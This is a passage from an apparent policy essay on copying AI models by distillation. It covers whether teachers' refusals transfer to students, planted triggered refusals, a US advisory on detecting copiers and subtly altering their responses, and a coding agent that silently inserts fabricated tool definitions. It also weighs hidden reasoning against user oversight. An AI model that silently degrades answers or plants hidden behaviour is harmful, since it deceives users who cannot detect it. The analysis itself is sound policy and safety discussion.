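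*Imprinting* comes close to testing this idea. Its training data came from 16,364 science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept a question only if every version of the teacher had produced a correct answer to it. Students of every version therefore saw the same questions and only correct answers. A copier who filters for correctness would likewise have no obvious reason to discard the careful teacher's answers. The careful teacher's students inherited some of its caution but did not become consistently better at refusing harmful requests.

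A developer might try to plant a specific refusal instead, but when Mansurov and colleagues planted triggered refusals, the refusals barely transferred through text. The group also warns against relying on distillation to remove a teacher's hidden properties, and the same unreliability makes planted refusals a weak safeguard.

Another possibility is to put the caution inside useful answers, so that a copier can't remove it without losing the answers too. This could easily backfire, as the "boundary" responses in Zhang and colleagues' data seem to have done with small student models.

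It would also conflict with the defences above, because the original's developer can't hide the model's reasoning from copiers and also rely on that reasoning to pass on good habits. A company that can plant caution in a competitor's model could also plant other things, which gives copiers a reason to look for whatever was planted and train it away.

### The American advisory, and who pays for the controls

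The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends three immediate actions to US AI companies. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance or subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. The second is to subtly alter responses to suspected copiers. The third is to share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access, because a campaign spread across all of them may look harmless to each.

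OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already started working together against distillation by April, according to *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026). Sharing seems the most useful of the three actions because it addresses the copier's ability to switch teachers. Altered responses look less dependable, since the advisory reports that copiers have quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. It also reports that copiers switch automatically to another route when a company blocks them.

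None of the three actions would add a refusal, a classifier or a monitor to a copy. The agencies would have to address whoever develops or hosts the copy to get those safeguards added.

Safeguards against copying also burden honest customers. At a false-positive rate just under 0.1%, Anthropic's classifier could wrongly block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so some customers pay for answers they should have received. Some developers also had to update their software. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away copiers, involving trillions of tokens, and admits that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing.

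Altered responses could harm a customer more than a block would, because a blocked customer knows about it. Someone whose account wrongly looks suspicious might build on a subtly worse answer without ever finding out. Libon and colleagues also describe leaked source code showing that Anthropic's coding agent could silently insert fabricated tool definitions into the system prompt as a defence against distillation.

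O'Shei objects on safety grounds to hiding the reasoning that users pay for. In long automated tasks, the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. If the user can't see it, a failing agent may run for longer and do more damage before anyone stops it. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but a summary gives the user even less information. Developers can still monitor the full reasoning, so hiding it moves this oversight from users to them.

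Researchers lose access as well. Many companies have restricted the token probabilities their services once returned, because copiers could exploit them. A university group that opens an account and runs a large safety evaluation on its first day would also match one of the advisory's warning signs. Anyone outside these companies who wants to measure what a copy inherits from a commercial system now has little more than the commercial system's text, and collecting enough of it could get their account banned.
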